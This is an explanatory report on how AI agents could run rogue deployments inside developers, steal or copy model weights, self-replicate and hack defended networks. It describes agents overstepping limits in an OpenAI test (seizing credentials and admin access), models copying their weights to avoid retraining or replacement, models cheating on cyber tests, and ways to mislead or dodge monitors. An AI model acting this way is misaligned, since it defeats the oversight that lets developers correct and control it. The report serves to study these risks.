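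An agent's opportunities depend on the company's safeguards. David Rein, the METR researcher who wrote the strategies, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. He found that an agent could use employees' normal tools for starting long cloud jobs to run something that nobody was watching, with enough capacity for about one copy of a frontier model. He also disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort.

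But Rein could plan in private, whereas an agent plans largely in writing. METR says monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned model within days, or weeks at most, because the model would have to take many actions to achieve anything important. By then the model might have planted some weaknesses for later use, but the company could find and reverse most of them.

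METR concluded that agents at all four companies could plausibly have started a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running once the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The companies had considerable influence over what the public learned. Each could leave without explanation until it approved the use of its non-public information, so a company that disliked its results could have withdrawn unnoticed. The companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted these changes only where it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and says that some interesting supporting details were lost. It also left out some unflattering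 claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main question. However, the companies could not veto the report as a whole, although they had held that right over some of METR's earlier reports.

The evidence on safeguards is strongest for Anthropic because METR tested the monitors there from inside. The weaknesses Rein found therefore don't show that Anthropic was less secure than the other three developers.

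### What agents reached inside OpenAI

Four months after METR's study period ended, OpenAI had a real case. The case fell outside METR's investigation, so almost all public information about it comes from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its key findings.

Agents began interfering with the test on 9 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face. One tried to get into the machine it was supposed to hack by putting an altered version of a trusted test program on OpenAI's package server for the machine to load. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine loaded it.

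The most serious break-in came on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known flaw to take control of a machine in the research environment and moved from there to connected systems. They read 956 secrets, meaning stored passwords, keys and other credentials. Some of these belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, as Axios also reported. The agents also gained administrator control of a cluster that supported the virtual computers in which OpenAI runs agents, and they made changes that may have exposed a small part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet.

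One agent also took control of parts of a running test that other agents were connecting to. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a fuller account from OpenAI, in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

On the same day, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package server without repeating the original break-in. A company that removes one group of agents may therefore still be at risk from anything that group left where other agents can find it.

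OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, more than two and a half hours before the agents read the secrets. Staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert and three minutes after an agent had solved its assigned task in the intended way. By then, the agents had also taken over the cluster. During the clean-up, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

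OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or how its products worked. In its technical report, OpenAI records no attempt by the agents to copy model weights or start extra copies of a model, and does not say whether they could have reached the weights. Because the agents held credentials for several internal systems, the absence of such attempts is better evidence of their goals than of what they could have done.

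OpenAI had started the July agents itself and was using them for a test, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense. But much of what they did fits METR's conclusion. They escaped proper attention for days and lost their access soon after staff began a serious investigation.

Agents were harder to remove when staff did not understand the problem. Less than two days after OpenAI rebuilt the package server in July, agents had found another way to reach the internet through it. METR judged that agents could not survive a high-priority effort to shut them down, but a company makes that effort only once it recognises the problem.

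### Why an intruder might stay inside

An intruder who runs a model inside the company that built it does not have to copy the weights out or find chips to run them on. The developer's chips already suit the model, and the developer pays for them. 80,000 Hours describes AI companies as "vast piles of compute", which makes them very attractive to a misaligned model.

The weights may also be better protected than the machines that run them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must approve access to the weights, so an agent trying to copy them would have to persuade somebody to help. Running a model might require only the ordinary tools for starting a job.

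A stolen copy becomes outdated, while a rogue deployment could switch to each new model as the developer finished it. It could also read new research as staff wrote it up. An agent that wanted to influence the next model would have easier access to the training data and code.

In their study of handoff, Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle". Misaligned agents could influence the training of the next model or sabotage the tests that should reveal its flaws, and the new model could do the same to its successor. This cycle is hypothetical so far, and people still approve the decisions to train and release models. But a developer might not notice the problem in time. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

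People who direct agents may have the same reasons to stay inside. GTG-50020, the criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies, wanted to use an unreleased Claude model and did not need its own copy. A state with few chips might get more from several weeks of hidden access to a rival's newest model than from weights it could run only slowly.

The main drawback of running on the developer's own machines, rather than as a stolen copy elsewhere, is that the developer can switch them off. A large rogue deployment would also take computing capacity from researchers, who would probably notice. A few extra agents would hardly stand out at a company that already runs 30,000.

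The better choice therefore depends on what the intruder wants. An agent that needs extra compute to finish a task this week has good reason to stay. An agent that expects the developer to shut it down has more reason to leave, although it could use the developer's compute while preparing to go, as the power-seeking agent did in Bollinger and colleagues' scenario.

### Who watches the agents

How long a small rogue deployment lasts depends mainly on monitoring, and people can do very little of that themselves. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of these, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors pass on between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its coding agents' transcripts for review.

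These proportions matter because the automated monitors do not reliably pick out the right cases. Rein found that they did not cover certain cloud jobs at Anthropic. OpenAI had a similar gap in July, when its software for checking agents' reasoning was not running on the hacking tests.

A monitor that is a language model can also be misled by the text it reads. Rein found it easy to mislead monitors this way, and explicitly warning them did not help. The models he worked with were very bad at misleading monitors, even with his guidance, but future models may be better at it. Anthropic has been fixing the flaws he reported, one of them within a day, though Rein suspected that others remained.

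Developers mostly use their own models as monitors, partly because it is difficult to get permission to use another company's. A monitor may therefore have to report agents that run on a copy of the same model, and if that model is misaligned, it might not report them. A developer can check for this by inserting invented examples of bad behaviour and seeing whether the monitor flags them. According to 80,000 Hours, companies were not doing this on a large scale in May 2026, because most did not yet think such collusion was a problem.

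A monitor that can read an agent's reasoning still has a large advantage. METR found that the most capable models at all four companies could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so the monitor has a good chance of seeing a plan before the agent acts on it. The July agents discussed their attack openly in their reasoning. The advantage would shrink if future models could plan without writing, or if training taught them to leave out incriminating thoughts. The four companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which makes it more likely that the text reflects what the models are doing.

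## How could model weights leave a developer, and what would a thief still need?

Weights could leave a developer if an outsider broke in and copied them, if an employee or contractor took them, or if a model copied its own weights out. To use a very large model, the thief would need at least a couple of dozen specialised chips, software that can run the model, money, and somewhere to run it unnoticed. In experiments, language models have broken into test machines and installed working copies of a model there. But the researchers had put the weights within the models' reach and left the machines almost undefended.

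### Five grades of attacker

RAND's 2024 report is the standard account of weight theft. Researchers interviewed 32 experts for it, including security staff at frontier developers. The report grades attacks by operational capacity, meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same grades to stolen research, and Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, used them to predict how well developers would protect themselves.

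| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some security experience | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group or disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | State-backed group or intelligence agency |
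| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The strongest states, for their top priorities |

Insiders have much less money and skill than a criminal group, but they start with access to sensitive systems. RAND puts both in OC3 because a company has to invest about as much to defend against one as the other.

Agents make these grades harder to apply, because the grades depend largely on how much skilled labour an attacker can afford, and agents can now supply some of it cheaply. In an earlier RAND study, people generally struggled with hacking tasks even with AI help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made hacking skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. A lone hacker with $10,000 may therefore be able to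 do some of what used to take a criminal group. But agents can't provide the legal protection, intercepted communications or people on the ground that intelligence agencies have.

### Nine categories of attack

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Each is a way of getting closer to the weights, and a real theft would usually combine several. The report predates today's agents, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on more recent evidence.

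| Category | Example | Difference an agent makes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Attacking software that the company has not updated | Large |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Large |
| Undermining access controls | Using a flaw in the system that checks logins | Large |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finding a poorly protected extra copy of the weights | Large |
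| AI-specific attacks | Imitating a model by training on its answers | Moderate |
| Supply chain attacks | Getting in through a supplier | Large for software, small for hardware |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | Moderate |
| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | Tapping a communications line | Small |
| Physical access | Breaking into a building | Small |

Agents make the most difference in attacks that happen entirely on computers. Some of these attacks succeed mainly because the defender made a mistake, such as exposing a password or misconfiguring a system. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even OC1 attackers could exploit such mistakes to steal research. The July agents found exposed credentials and used them against Hugging Face.

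Agents can also try more often, which improves their odds. RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds. If that chance were 2 per cent, 50 independent attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts on the same company are not independent, because they face the same defences and a failed one may alert the staff. The criminal group GTG-50020 failed on every route it tried.

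The AI-specific category includes distillation, which takes no weights. American security agencies warned about it in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer's own agents can also cause leaks by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a whole company's code might show staff material they aren't allowed to see.

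Agents are less useful for attacks that depend on people. An agent can write a convincing message, but bribery also requires money and a willing employee. Agents add little to physical attacks, because an agent would have to hire or deceive somebody to enter the building.

### Outsiders, insiders and the models themselves

To steal a model's weights, an outsider has to get into the company's systems, gain permission to read the weights, and move a very large file out. This is probably no easier before the developer releases the model than after, and Delaney and colleagues think it may even be harder.

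RAND cites two leaks of leading models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in 2024. Neither is a clear example of a break-in, because Meta had already shared its model with selected researchers and Mistral had shared its model with early customers. GTG-50020 did try to break in, but not to copy weights.

RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that human insiders were a serious one. One insider, Linwei Ding, stole Google's chip secrets but no model weights. Staff can also leak things by mistake. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak did not include the model's weights.

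Dean defines self-exfiltration as a model copying itself to any storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay, even if nobody ever runs the copy.

A model does not automatically have access to its own weights. The chips that run the model read the weights to produce each word, but an agent's commands usually run on a different computer, which may hold no copy of the weights. To steal them, the agent would have to get from that computer into the systems that store them, much as an employee without permission would.

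As far as the published investigations show, the "escaped" models that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) sent only commands, not their weights, to outside computers.

Models have tried to exfiltrate their own weights in controlled tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Meinke and colleagues found that several models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them.

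In both experiments, the researchers gave the model a strong reason to leave. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously in its tests, even though models' measured ability to do so had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. The experiments show that models may try to escape under particular pressures, but they are weak evidence of a general tendency to do so.

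### How long the copying takes

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes a thousand times as long, about 185 days.

The same calculation gives very different results for smaller files.

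| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with one trillion parameters | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 812 gigabytes | 1.8 hours | 75 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B, a public model from Alibaba | 119 gigabytes | 16 minutes | 11 days |
| A short text explaining a research secret | 10 kilobytes | Almost instant | Under a tenth of a second |

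A slow connection gives the developer time to notice the theft. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant that puts the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days. A thief copying the largest of these models at the faster speed would finish on the first day. At the slower speed, the thief would have only about 5 per cent of that model after 10 days, which would be useless, but about 90 per cent of the 119-gigabyte model. A slow connection therefore protects large models much better than small ones, and it does not protect a research secret that fits on a few pages.

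Developers can make weights harder to steal by capping the total traffic that leaves the computers holding them. The cap can't be zero because the computers must send answers to customers, but text answers are very small compared with a model.

Anthropic announced such a cap on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). It called its controls preliminary and expected to lower the limits over time, until even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would find it very hard to copy the weights before somebody noticed. OpenAI keeps its internal systems off the internet unless it specifically allows a connection, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

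### After the theft

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture to use it.

The chips have to hold the whole model in memory. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them, plus some more to leave room for the model to work. Air and colleagues put the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 25 would cost roughly $60 to $100 an hour, or $550,000 to $880,000 a year.

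An OC3 criminal group could just about afford to run one copy for a year on its $1 million budget, with little left for the theft. A state could easily run many copies. An agent acting alone would first have to earn or steal the money, and Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing when METR tested it.

Needing the architecture as well as the weights is unlikely to stop a capable thief. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it takes up far less space and many more employees need to know it. A thief may also be able to infer it from the weights. Free software can run models with a published architecture, but if the architecture is secret, a thief might have to adapt that software or steal the developer's.

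Encryption could be a bigger obstacle, because a thief who copied only the encrypted files would also need the keys. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption among the protections for unreleased weights, both in storage and in transit.

The thief must then keep the model running without anyone finding it. This is fairly easy for a state with its own data centres, since no outsider needs to know what runs in them. An agent would probably have to use rented or hacked machines, whose owner might notice the activity and switch them off. Air and colleagues list several possible signs of such activity, including very large file transfers and unusual use of chips. These signs are less useful at companies that do AI work, where staff move and run large models every day.

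### Experiments in which models copied themselves

An agent would be harder to shut down if it had working copies on several machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself, including its weights and the software it needs, on other machines without human supervision.

Early experiments tested parts of this process. *RepliBench*, a 2025 paper by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divided it into getting resources, copying out the weights, installing the model on new machines, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but no task covered the whole process. Also in 2025, Pan and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, which copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts to a machine they had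 already given it access to.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade were the first to test whether an AI agent could both break into a system and copy a model onto it. They ran the agent in one isolated environment, which also held the model's weights, and put a simple web application with a deliberate security flaw in another. They instructed the agent to break into the second environment and install a working copy of the model there, then let it work without human help. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

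The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Some attempts ended because the model refused the task. Air and colleagues leave these out of their main results, but the last column here includes them.

| Model doing the copying | Release or type | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all attempts |
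|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Public weights | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Public weights | 33% | 27% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months. Each model made a few dozen attempts, so small differences between models could be due to chance, but a change this large is unlikely to be. Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. When Qwen3.5-122B did not refuse, it gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of attempts but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent.

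The copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies then spread to Finland and India. Each machine had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

Such a chain would usually have been much less reliable. In the isolated environments, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts at the second step and 6 per cent at the third, not counting refusals. At those rates, a copy would need an average of more than ten attempts to produce another.

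A frontier developer's network would be much harder to attack than these test machines. Each had one easily exploited flaw, no system for detecting intruders, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes one outside expert comparing such test environments to "soft jelly". The researchers also told the agents which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle in the real world.

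The experiment also left out the hardest part of stealing a secret model, because the agents could already read the weights they had to copy. In some successful attempts, the agents discovered without any suggestion from the researchers that the model was public, and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of copying it from their own machine. A frontier developer's unreleased weights would not be available there, and a 2-terabyte model would be about 17 times as large as the one in the experiment.

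The results therefore raise more concern about the spread of public models than about theft from developers. A criminal who wanted to release a self-copying agent could start with a model that anyone can download. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known kinds of hacking than about models escaping by themselves.

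*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, described the evidence on autonomous replication as conflicting. It based this on the 2025 experiments by Pan's and Black's groups, and found that neither had shown a model replicating for long under realistic conditions. Air and colleagues showed that a model can both break in and copy itself, but their agents did not have to find a target, pay for chips or hide from defenders. Air and colleagues' success rates are probably out of date, because more capable models have appeared since May, but higher rates on the same test would not show whether a model could do those three things.

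## How good are agents at breaking into defended networks?

The best agents can now take over a small but well-secured company network without human help, at least when nobody is there to stop them. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026, two OpenAI models did so in every run they completed. Both ran without their usual safeguards, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. A frontier developer also has a larger network and staff who respond to alarms, so the results don't show that an agent could take over a developer's network.

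### What each kind of test can show

Researchers test agents' hacking skill with single puzzles, with known flaws in real software, and with whole simulated networks.

A puzzle usually hides a flag behind one weakness. Puzzles are cheap to run and easy to score, so they are useful for comparing models. Before April 2025 no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them. But in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described puzzles as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders.

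A real break-in takes many steps, so a small chance of failure at each one adds up. An agent that got each of 32 steps right 95 per cent of the time, and couldn't retry, would complete the whole sequence in about one attempt in five. A high score on puzzles therefore doesn't show that an agent can carry out a long attack.

In tests of known flaws, the agent receives real software with a documented flaw and has to build a working attack that exploits it. This is closer to real hacking, because nobody designed the software to be hacked. But the agent doesn't have to find the flaw itself. The test also ends once the attack works, so it doesn't show what the agent could do next inside a company's network.

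A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether an agent can explore a network, plan an attack, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes. Ranges take a long time to build and run, so researchers usually make only about ten attempts with each model, and the success rates are rough. The results also depend on the range's design. In most ranges, the designers plant a weak route for the agent to find, which real companies don't do on purpose.

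### ExploitGym

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, consists of 898 tasks built from real cases of known flaws (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and similar browsers, and 193 involve the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. University researchers designed the test, while staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped run some of the experiments.

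The agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use the flaw to run its own code with permissions it should not have, which lets it read the flag. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent reads the flag and another AI model, after reading the record of the attempt, judges that the agent used the intended flaw. Two of the researchers tested the AI judging by assessing 58 attempts themselves. Of the two judging models, one agreed with them on all 58 attempts and the other on 56.

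Wang and colleagues first ran the tasks with several standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit per task. They then switched the defences on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Flags found | Successes | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
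| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

In May 2026, the best model, Mythos Preview, solved about 17 per cent of the tasks, and ordinary defences stopped most of its attacks. More time would have helped it, since it was still solving new tasks after six hours, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

These results come from special access programmes that remove the developers' filters. When the researchers switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, and in 88 per cent of cases the filters blocked it before it had taken any action.

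OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 42.4 per cent by September, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Differences in time limits or scoring could explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it.

Nobody knows what the highest possible score is. Many of the flaws came from automated testing, which looks for inputs that make a program crash or misuse its memory, and such flaws don't always let an attacker take control of the program. Working attacks are so difficult to make that Wang and colleagues don't have one for every task, so they can't always tell an impossible task from a very hard one. Astra's 42.4 per cent may therefore be closer to the highest possible score than it looks.

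Impossible tasks also make it hard to say how persistent a good agent should be. Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged a flaw unusable. It solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, at about a sixth of the cost. An agent that never gives up will solve more hard tasks but will also spend longer on impossible ones, which is how the July attack began.

### What cheating does to the scores

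AISI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in 12.6 per cent of its runs in the institute's cyber tests, and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Testers overstate a model's ability if they count these runs as successes, but may understate it if they count them as failures, because the model might have succeeded without cheating. If testers catch all the cheating, a rate of 12.6 per cent can shift a score by at most 12.6 percentage points. This is too little to explain the large differences between recent models, but it could easily change the order of two models with similar scores.

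ExploitGym shows how much the choice of scoring rule can matter. GPT-5.5 found 210 flags but used the intended flaw for only 120 of them, so counting flags alone would have raised its score by 75 per cent. In most of the other cases the researchers examined, the agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. In a few, it had decided the original flaw was unusable and searched the software for a new one. Wang and colleagues do not count these attempts as successes but do regard them as evidence of skill. The number of flags may be the better measure of danger, because a real attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

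Some shortcuts involve attacking the test itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes decoy tests, based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the security systems around the test instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' models have, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never tried it and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result suggests Astra's higher scores do not come from this kind of cheating.

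### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's first major range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all 10.

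OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then did better on it and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved (Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it.

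| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

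With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 successes out of 10 could easily be chance. The Zero Energy results are much clearer. A model with a 78 per cent success rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher. GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but an unrelated technical fault ended it early.

Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on the machines.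 Unlike in the earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a way in.

The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to gain administrator control of the research section, without further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The quickest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

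RAND's lowest grade of attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could afford five runs at the median cost, but would have trouble buying them because the public version has cyber safeguards that AISI switched off for its runs.

AISI was most struck that the models treated the network as a research problem, testing ideas by experiment and building their own tools. The institute had never seen models do this in its ranges. Defences that depend on attackers using familiar tools may therefore work less well against such agents.

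Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than AISI had planned or than a real network would be. The most important was a configuration mistake that let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares them to an attacker who already has a foothold in the company. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections because it worked badly on simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards.

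The network also had no security staff, human or AI, to investigate alarms or remove intruders, though software could block some attacks automatically. The test therefore did not measure whether the models could have stayed hidden or kept their access.

The lack of internet access may also have held the models back, and AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better supporting software or help from a person could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI therefore considers the results a lower bound.

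### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be under a set of company rules called the Preparedness Framework. The top rating for hacking skill is Critical, and a model gets it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks for them, without human help.
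- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets when it has only a general goal.

OpenAI first gave the rating to GPT-6 Astra, on 1 September 2026. In OpenAI's tests with security experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, another test of known flaws. Those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, according to noze, and also found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

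The rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it added these safeguards, and at first offered the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. In November, it also gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating.

AISI says its Zero Energy results support the rating. They are relevant mainly to the second condition, because the models had only a general goal and no planted route. The results are good independent evidence, but they come from one simulated network where the models started with too much access.

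The evidence for the first condition comes mostly from OpenAI. Irregular tested Astra on real systems in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges but none at the highest difficulty. Astra can thus meet OpenAI's definition of Critical and still fail against the hardest targets testers have given it.

### How fast the skill is growing

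AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, the longest task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). That change raises the implied growth in a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold.

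Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed even the faster trend. These estimates also understate what a well-funded attacker could do, because AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many.

The latest models have improved further. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July. In Irregular's tests of multi-step attacks, the success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts in 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

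In August, models that anyone can download trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Attackers can run these models without a developer's filters or supervision, and often cheaply. A long test on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

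If the gap stays at seven months, a downloadable model could match GPT-6 Astra by about April 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI has warned that the past gap does not predict whether such models will repeat the more recent jumps in skill.

Attacks on real organisations have changed more slowly. In September the NCSC had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the new capabilities (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November it had reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI, but the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI was mainly making the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

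After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations.

### How a frontier developer differs from a test network

None of these tests simulates a frontier developer. Zero Energy comes closest, because its fictional company also has valuable research to protect. But the company has no model weights, no training clusters, and no large population of agents already working inside its network.

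A frontier developer also has security staff, who can make a big difference if they act. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports a test in which human experts from the American cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two real organisations and got into both. Staff at one, a water facility, quickly noticed and isolated the intrusion, while the other, a government body, failed to act on its security alerts.

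GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would have given a good security team many hours to respond, if something had alerted them. The quickest run might have finished before a slow team could stop it. That run took slightly less time than OpenAI's staff needed on 19 July to begin stopping the agents in OpenAI's own network.

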